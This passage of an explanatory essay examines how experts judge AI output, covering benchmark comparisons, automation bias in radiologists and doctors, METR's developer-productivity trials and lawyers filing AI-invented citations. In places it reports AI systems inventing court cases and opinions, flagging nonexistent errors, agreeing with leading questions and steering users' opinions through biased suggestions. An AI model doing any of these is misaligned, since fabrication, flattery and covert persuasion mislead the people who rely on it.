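The researchers tested whether a model performed like an expert by adding it to the panel and checking whether agreement fell. Overall agreement stayed about the same with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano but dropped with the two Gemini models, largely because they scored papers too generously. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, yet one Gemini model scored it as meeting eight of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and the other scored it as meeting all ten.

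The more experts disagree, the easier this test is to pass, because another opinion stands out less among scattered ones. A model can also pass it by making the same mistakes as the experts.

### Errors the human evaluator missed

The same study used one person's list of errors as the answer key. A trainee clinician-scientist with a background in biostatistics looked for contradictions within the papers and found 13, and the team then discussed the results. The researchers compared these with the contradictions the models reported. When a model reported one that the trainee had not listed, they went back to the papers to check it.

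| Model | Of the trainee's 13, found in the full papers | Real ones the trainee had missed | False ones | Of the trainee's 13, found when shown only the relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 1 | no result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

GPT-5 reported eight contradictions in the full papers. Anyone marking it against the trainee's list would have counted seven of these as false alarms, but only two were. The trainee still did better overall, finding 13 of at least 18 real contradictions compared with GPT-5's six, though neither list would have made a good answer key by itself.

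False reports were also a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the numbers in a subgroup didn't add up, then showed in the same answer that they did. GPT-5 Nano reported nonexistent inconsistencies in results and sample sizes. The last column suggests that the models could detect most contradictions but missed them in a long document, so an expert's opinion of a model can depend on how much text they give it at once.

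The pattern was similar for irrelevant references. GPT-5 flagged some in two of the papers. It was wrong about the first, but in the second it identified three references that did seem irrelevant and that the human check had missed. A reader who checked only the first claim would have correctly concluded that the model had invented faults, but would have missed its apparently correct findings in the second paper.

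### Tidy tasks and rare disasters

Sceptics can object that tests like GDPval are tidier than real work. The requests include all the context a model needs, the model has nobody to consult, and no client changes their mind. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval, their own test, leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal information, specialised company software or communication with other people. When they cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

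However, graders considered 89 per cent of the requests about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's economists found a correlation of 0.34, across 19 kinds of business department, between GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval and the growth in use of the company's most capable models. A positive correlation is what we would expect if the test measures something useful, but this is weak evidence. Improvement on the test would account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in growth, and with 19 departments a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

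Newer tests are meant to be harder or messier, and their results vary widely. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, on which the leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5 per cent. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which also covers finance and law among other fields, reports a top score of 12 per cent. Neither percentage shows how an ordinary banker or lawyer would do on the same tasks.

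The gap looks like the sampling example on a larger scale. GDPval's designers chose occupations by their share of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan and colleagues call this a mistake, because they want to track the most advanced models in the fields where those models will matter most. They therefore leave out government, one of the sectors where the best models of 2025 came closest to professionals. That choice suits someone following AI progress, but a council officer who wants help with a committee report would learn more from GDPval.

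The other objection is that an average preference can hide rare but serious errors. A model that does the better job 85 times in 100 but makes a dangerous mistake twice may be a bad replacement for a colleague who makes one such mistake in 1,000 jobs. GPT-5 lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons, and about 3 per cent of the ratings of those losses were "catastrophic", so the rate was roughly just under 2 in every 100 pieces of work. The paper's estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of such mistakes.

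An average can hide serious errors. In the Johannesburg study, GPT-5 Nano's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' overall, but seven of its 75 written answers contained misreadings or inventions. One contained the false claim that a study had a critical flaw, the lack of appropriate controls. Anyone relying on that answer would have rejected sound evidence. The larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no such errors on the same 75 questions.

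There is no comparable count for the professionals, because nobody asked GDPval's graders how much of their losing work was catastrophic. Professionals also give wrong diagnoses, and their rate might be higher or lower than 2 in 100. The objection shows that a win rate alone can't justify handing dangerous work to a model. To show that the model is more dangerous than the people it would replace, a sceptic would need to count serious errors by both.

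### A test an expert could run

An employment lawyer who suspects that a model is poor at employment law could test it without OpenAI's budget. The lawyer should choose the questions before opening the chatbot, because it is tempting to keep making up new ones until the model fails and then stop. The lawyer might take every tenth client query from the past year until there are 60, so that the mix of hard and routine questions matches the firm's real work. If the rare hard cases are the main worry, the lawyer can add 20 of those and score them separately.

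For the baseline, a colleague of ordinary experience answers the same questions with the same documents and the time they would normally get. Old answers from the firm's files would also work, as long as none of the judges wrote them. The model should answer each question more than once, since a single reply may be unusually good or bad. When the Johannesburg team put eight questions about each of two papers to GPT-5 thirty times, about 8 per cent of its replies differed from its usual reply to the same question.

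Someone who won't be judging then removes the names, puts all the answers into the same plain format and shuffles them. Judges may still recognise the model's answer by its style, so after choosing the better answer, each judge can write down which one they think came from the model. If the model does much worse when judges guess correctly than when they guess wrongly, the judges may be reacting to the answer's origin, though the model's weakest answers may also be the easiest to recognise.

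The judges should agree on grades of severity in advance. They could use GDPval's categories of dangerous, unfit for use, and usable but weaker. They should apply the same grades to the colleague's answers and the model's, and look up every suspected error before counting it. They can also score severity numerically, as in the MQM method for translations, where a major error weighs five times as much as a minor one. A lawyer might want a much larger ratio for a missed filing deadline.

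One judge isn't enough, given how often GDPval's graders disagreed. Two or three people should mark everything separately and compare notes only at the end. They can check the statute to settle a disagreement about a point of law, but if they disagree about whether a letter is too blunt, they should report that disagreement as part of the result.

A test of 60 questions can detect a large gap between the model and the colleague but not a small one, because the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way if the model wins half of them. The test is even less informative about rare, dangerous errors. If none appears in *n* independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Sixty answers without a dangerous error are therefore compatible with a true rate of 1 in 20, and it would take about 300 such answers to bring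 the upper limit down to 1 in 100.

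## Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

An employment lawyer who sets up a fair test still has to decide which model to use, which documents to give it and how to word the questions. Those decisions take knowledge of AI tools and very little employment law. In the heuristic, "the more you know" refers to the subject of the output, but it can also refer to the tool. The lawyer may know dismissal law thoroughly but type one-line questions into the chatbot that came with the office software. A programmer may get far better answers from the same chatbot without being able to tell which of them are legally wrong.

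### Who wants to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) studied knowledge of the tool in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They used multiple-choice tests to measure AI literacy, which they define as objective knowledge about AI, and found that people with lower scores tended to be more receptive, or willing to use AI. In an online poll of 301 people, 64 per cent predicted the opposite, that those who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

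The researchers mostly found the reverse. The table shows how receptivity changed with each extra correct answer on the 17- or 25-question test.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | How far they would let a chatbot write their assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
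| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with statements such as that AI products make life easier (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 consumers, first group | The same preference, on ten tasks that call for human qualities (1–7) | −0.12 |
| 1,006 consumers, second group | The same preference, on ten similar tasks that do not (1–7) | +0.08 |

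Most of these effects are small. In the sample of US adults, someone who got ten more questions right out of 25 would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale. In the first five studies in the table, test scores accounted for 0.5 to 10 per cent of the variation in receptivity. Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive in those with more AI talent, even after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. But they measured talent with an index of job titles, coursework and programming activity, which is weak evidence of what the people in the opinion survey knew.

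The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who hears that a program can predict whether a joke is funny may imagine that it has a sense of humour, while someone who knows that it works by pattern matching is less impressed. Among the US adults, low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", but this sense of magic accounted for only about 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10-point drop.

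The last study in the table supports the explanation better. One group considered tasks such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the other considered tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew more about AI were less willing to give it the first kind of task but more willing to give it the second.

Careless answering could produce part of this pattern. People who click at random do badly on the test, and their preference ratings average near the middle of the scale. Where attentive people prefer a human, those ratings look like greater enthusiasm for AI. The researchers screened most of their samples with attention checks, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

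Even taken at face value, the results do not confirm the heuristic. In the study of 1,000 online participants, people with higher test scores rated AI as *more* capable at tasks such as writing a news article, although they were slightly less keen on AI products. Nobody in these studies judged output in a field they had trained in. The closest evidence comes from the 401 online workers, who took a quiz on history, biology, geography and literature. Those who scored higher had used AI less (a correlation of −0.24), but the study did not show whether they had noticed more errors.

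### Why AI experts are more hopeful

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the US public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and a separate group of AI experts. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. It also found that 47 per cent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public. The public's mood had hardly changed by June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) found that 9 per cent of adults were more excited than concerned and 52 per cent were more concerned than excited.

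These surveys measured something different from what Tully and colleagues measured, so the findings do not conflict. Receptivity is willingness to use AI for a task, trust is willingness to rely on its answer without checking, and expected benefit is a forecast about a person's life or a whole country. A researcher may expect AI to transform medicine by 2045 and still refuse to let today's chatbot compile a reference list. The public also separates use from benefit. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 49 per cent had used a chatbot, but only 16 per cent expected AI to be good for society and 40 per cent expected it to be bad.

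The two sets of results agree where they overlap. Tully and colleagues' high scorers feared AI less than low scorers did, much as Pew's experts worried less than the public. Neither result shows that knowledge makes people optimistic. Optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI, and their income then depends on it.

### Judging one's own work with AI

Knowing about AI does not necessarily help people judge the work they do with it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, an entrance exam for US law schools. Participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once per question. On average they got 12.98 questions right but thought they had got 16.50. GPT-4o alone averaged more, 13.65, although 55 per cent of participants beat it. In an earlier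 study, people without AI averaged 9.45 on the same questions.

The participants also overrated the model. Before starting, they guessed on average that it would get 16.5 of the 20 questions right by itself. After using it on all 20, they guessed 17.7. Some people must have entered impossible numbers, because the answers vary too widely for a 20-point scale, but the average guess also rose in subgroups whose answers look normal. Using the model without learning which answers were wrong made people's opinion of it less accurate.

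Participants then rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding did no better on the test but guessed higher scores, so they overestimated themselves by more, with a correlation of 0.21. A second experiment, with 245 people using AI, gave a correlation of 0.20. The link is weak, since technical understanding accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and applying it in practice, showed an even weaker link or none. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes one of the researchers as saying "Higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is a stronger claim than these numbers justify.

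The literacy scores were also self-ratings. People who tend to overrate themselves may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test results, which would produce the same correlation even if real knowledge did no harm. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a model nor how well they did on the task. Tully and colleagues avoided this problem by testing AI literacy, which Fernandes and colleagues did not do.

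AI may not have caused the overestimation either. In the second experiment, the 207 people who worked without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for those who had it, even though AI raised scores by about 3.6 points. These results don't support the suggestion in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) that AI makes it harder for people to judge themselves because a novice can now produce work that looks like an expert's.

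### How the setup changes what an expert sees

Suppose a tax accountant asks a chatbot about an allowance that changed this year. A free version with web search turned off may give last year's figure, because it relies on what the model learned in training. A stronger paid model that can search, or that has the new law attached, is more likely to give the current figure. If the accountant writes "The allowance is still the same, isn't it?", the model may just agree. The accountant could judge every answer correctly and still form a different opinion of AI depending on the setup and the wording.

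Some experiments on professional work measured the effect of choices that depend on knowing the tool. On the GDPval tasks in 2025, choosing GPT-5 over GPT-4o tripled the success rate, and shortening the requests lowered it. In the Johannesburg study, GPT-5 found far more contradictions when given only the relevant passages than when given the full papers. Selecting those passages also required knowledge of the subject.

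Defenders of AI often tell disappointed experts to use a better model or prompt. The advice is sometimes right, but defenders can use it to excuse any failure, since there is always another model or prompt to try. An expert can test the advice by putting the same questions to the recommended setup, then judging the old and new answers after someone else has shuffled them. If the serious errors remain, the original setup was not the main problem.

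An expert's judgement of a poor setup can also be useful. Many people ask short questions of whatever model a free service gives them, and an expert who does the same learns what those people will get. But the expert should name the model, the date, the documents supplied and the wording of the questions, because "AI is bad at tax" could refer to any of the accountant's setups.

### Recognising AI-written text

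Frequent chatbot users may learn to recognise machine-written prose, which is a different skill from getting good answers. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. On average, participants did little better than chance, and only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50 per cent.

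That count somewhat understates how well people did, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each had read. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course identified 97 and 99 per cent of the AI-written statements, but with only two judges, even a perfect score would have a margin running from 34 to 100 per cent. Ramos's method helps avoid overgeneralising to other people, but it cannot show that a few individuals are very good at the task.

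Subject experts were not reliably better than anyone else. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified who had written 54 per cent of manuscripts in their own specialty, and 17 medical school admissions readers did so for 56 per cent of personal statements. Awareness helped more in one small study of conversations, where participants who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who did not.

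Experience with AI writing can make readers much better at detecting it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks…* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such people judged whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. They read whole articles and their answers were pooled, so a single reader with one paragraph would probably do worse.

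Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether people can acquire the skill quickly. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o. Some participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the rest found out only at the end. Those who got feedback after each pair were right 65.1 per cent of the time and improved as they went along, while the others were right 55.4 per cent of the time and did not improve.

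Without feedback, people were least accurate when they felt most certain, getting less than half of those answers right. One reason was that they expected human writing to be easier to read. Their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when they found the human passage more readable than the AI one. With feedback, that figure fell to 3.4. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition predict this result, since people need quick, clear feedback to learn which cues work, and those who spot "obvious AI" online rarely get it.

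Participants' accuracy in the Czech experiment did not depend on how often they used AI, which seems to conflict with the result for frequent ChatGPT users. But Milička and colleagues asked about AI use in general, and someone who uses a chatbot every day to fix spreadsheets may see little of its prose. The passages in their experiment were also much shorter than articles.

A reader who could always spot AI text would still learn only where it came from. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its passages did not have to be factually correct, so participants who recognised them had not checked any facts. People can also judge a text's quality without recognising its source. In several of the studies Ramos reviewed, evaluators took AI-written documents for human work and thought them better than the human ones. A reader who is good at spotting AI may instead mark down a sound answer for its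 mannerisms, as some trained readers of fiction may have done.

### What scientists do with AI

Experts' complaints are only part of the evidence about what they think of AI, because many of them also use it. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a global survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Only 27 per cent thought they had enough training in those tools. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week.

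So many scientists probably wouldn't keep using AI tools if they found them worthless, but daily use doesn't mean they trust AI in their own specialty. A physicist might use a chatbot for plotting code and grant summaries but never ask it about physics. Scientists are also under pressure to publish quickly, and according to the article in Issues in Science and Technology, this makes AI attractive whatever it does to the rigour of their work. The users themselves estimated the seven hours, and two of the organisations behind the survey develop or sell AI.

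Codreanu and colleagues also found that about 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Scientists with a growing backlog need their subject knowledge more than before, but have less time to apply it to each idea.

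## When experts accept wrong answers in their own field

Experts who see a machine's answer before working out their own can make mistakes they would not have made alone. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own correct judgement or other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation.

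Automation bias differs from an ordinary mistake because the person would have been right without the machine's suggestion. For example, a radiologist who would have found a small tumour alone misses it because software has already marked the scan as normal, so they look for signs that it is normal and search the rest less carefully. A tired radiologist, by contrast, may miss the tumour with or without the software. To show automation bias, researchers need to know how well people do without the suggestion, which some of the best-known studies did not measure.

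### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The review's clearest example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. With each scan they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product that did not actually exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

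| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of those scans correctly. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups did about equally well, so a hospital that saw only those results would not have known which of its radiologists could resist a wrong suggestion.

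The table probably overstates the harm. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, and the correct ones may have helped, so the middle column does not show how well they would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a product with that error rate.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include an unaided comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so 18 times without AI and 14 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions, so the false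 marks did not seem to affect them, although 30 readings are too few to rule out a small effect.

Software errors can also harm skilled people's performance more than other people's. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. If the software misses a cancer that only the best readers would find on their own, it can worsen only their results.

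### Doctors given flawed advice by a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested the same problem with a language model. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could also use their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

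Three doctors who did not know which group they were marking scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

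These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors with flawed advice got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong, so they were not following it blindly. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

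No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising the first group's scores. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below its unaided level.

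The course on AI had not prevented the problem, so Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical reliability rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging those of three language models from different families.

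The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. But a warning about a particular case helps a doctor decide where to spend limited time, which general advice to be careful does not. The method may work less well outside the trial, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The light will be green if ChatGPT makes a mistake that the other three models would also make.

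### Developers who felt faster

Experts can spot the errors in a tool's output and still misjudge how useful the tool is to them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025 with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time.

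| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. They later estimated that it had taken 80, but the measured time was 119. The margin of error on the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the 20 per cent saving the developers estimated.

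The developers recognised bad code. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up what they accepted. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected the time their work took. A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so never sees how long the other way would have taken. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, they had good feedback on whether the code worked and almost none on whether AI had saved them time.

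The slowdown was larger on the tasks the developers knew best. The developers reported that their own experience left the AI little to add, and that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI could save a lot of time. The study also had only 16 developers, who recorded their own working times, so it is better evidence that a gap exists between belief and measurement than of the gap's size among programmers generally.

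METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (February 2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (between 38 per cent less and 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (between 15 per cent less and 9 per cent more). Both margins of error include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.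 Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

Most of these problems would make AI look less helpful than it was, and METR thinks it likely that developers were faster with AI by early 2026. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a 20 per cent speedup after adjusting for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions chosen to favour high figures. The slowdown found in early 2025 therefore can't be used to judge current tools. But developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster, since the developers in the first trial also believed, wrongly, that they were faster with it.

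Estimates of the benefit have since grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, METR found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had work less suited to AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

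These results are awkward for the heuristic. The developers knew their code very well and rejected most of what the AI offered, yet they still judged it too favourably overall. Experts' positive judgements of a tool need checking as much as their negative ones.

### How invented cases reached the courts

Lawyers have cited nonexistent cases in court filings, although anyone with access to a legal database could have checked them. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them little access to federal cases. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, they cited at least six invented decisions. When the court and the opposing side questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what appeared to be the full opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge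 fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026. Most of these cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

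The total omits fakes that nobody noticed and those that lawyers removed before filing, so it cannot show how often lawyers miss them. Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Many of these lawyers never assessed the citations at all. One told a court he had not checked the quotations because he did not know that AI often invents legal sources, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Others blamed their assistants, their IT or illness. Like the NASA scientists who skipped the references, these lawyers were experts in the subject who failed to check something that takes little expertise to check, so knowing that language models invent sources would have helped them more than knowing more law.

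Ignorance has become a less convincing excuse for lawyers who file AI errors. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has continued despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers may also meet AI output without asking for it. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Even legal research tools that look up real documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

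The number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, according to Robert. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Some of it may reflect delays in finding recent decisions, and other errors may be replacing invented cases. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer who looks up the cited case will find that it exists and will have to read it to discover the error.

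### Suggestions that shift opinions

An expert who rejects a wrong sentence may still be influenced by the suggestions around it. Requarth gives the example of a neuroscientist who asks AI for comments on grant proposals and feels free to ignore them. She can probably recognise bad science, but if the AI points out one problem in a draft, she may spend the afternoon on it and never think of a more important one, even if she rejects the proposed solution.

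beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* summarises two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, on this kind of influence. People wrote about contested issues such as the death penalty while an AI assistant offered to complete their sentences with text that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. The suggestions had more influence than similar arguments shown as ordinary text, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

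Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference. The result extends an earlier experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023). *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* found similar effects on the opinions of 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society.

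*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests how this happens. Interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions showed that writers spent much of the time they would normally use to form ideas on reading AI suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, even though the AI chose the suggestions they were judging.

The participants were not experts on the death penalty, and researchers cannot mark an opinion on it wrong. These experiments show how an unnoticed influence can work, but not that it works on specialists. Requarth points out that nobody has yet tracked such shifts in scientists using AI in their own field.

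The closest evidence about professionals predates chatbots. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. These prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as they did students', although the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted the influence, while the agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

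### What workers report about their own checking

A 2025 survey by Microsoft Research is more encouraging. It asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week how much critical thinking they did when using it. Mishra reports on an education blog that people confident in their own expertise said they thought more critically about AI output and that doing so took more effort, while those confident in the AI said they thought less critically.

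The survey measured neither expertise nor the errors people caught, so Mishra goes too far in listing better detection of inconsistencies and overreach among its findings. People plausibly check more when they know what to look for, but someone who works hard at checking may still check the wrong things. The estate agents show that professionals can be mistaken about how they reached a judgement, and METR's developers misjudged whether AI had saved them time even though they had recorded their own working times.

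The survey also does not show whether people check less because they trust the AI, or come to trust it because they have not checked enough to find its mistakes.

### Conditions for catching the error

An expert who has already reached an answer can at least see when the AI disagrees. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ordinary participants first decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Nobody in this part of the experiment saw the AI's answer first, so the result does not show how much committing to an answer beforehand helped.

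Making their own diagnosis first does not always protect doctors either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's response. When the response was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, even though they tended to rate the response as neutral or poor. Showing them the model's reasoning did not remove the effect. The NASA scientists were much better protected, because they had known the contents of their papers for years and could look up anything they doubted.

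The expert's exact specialism also matters. The readers who ignored false marks on brain scans were the most experienced in the study, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI more often. Even within one case, people can answer one question correctly and then accept the AI's wrong answer to the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast scans and then recommended what to do. When they classified a scan correctly but the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they followed the AI to the wrong recommendation 19.4 per cent of the time.

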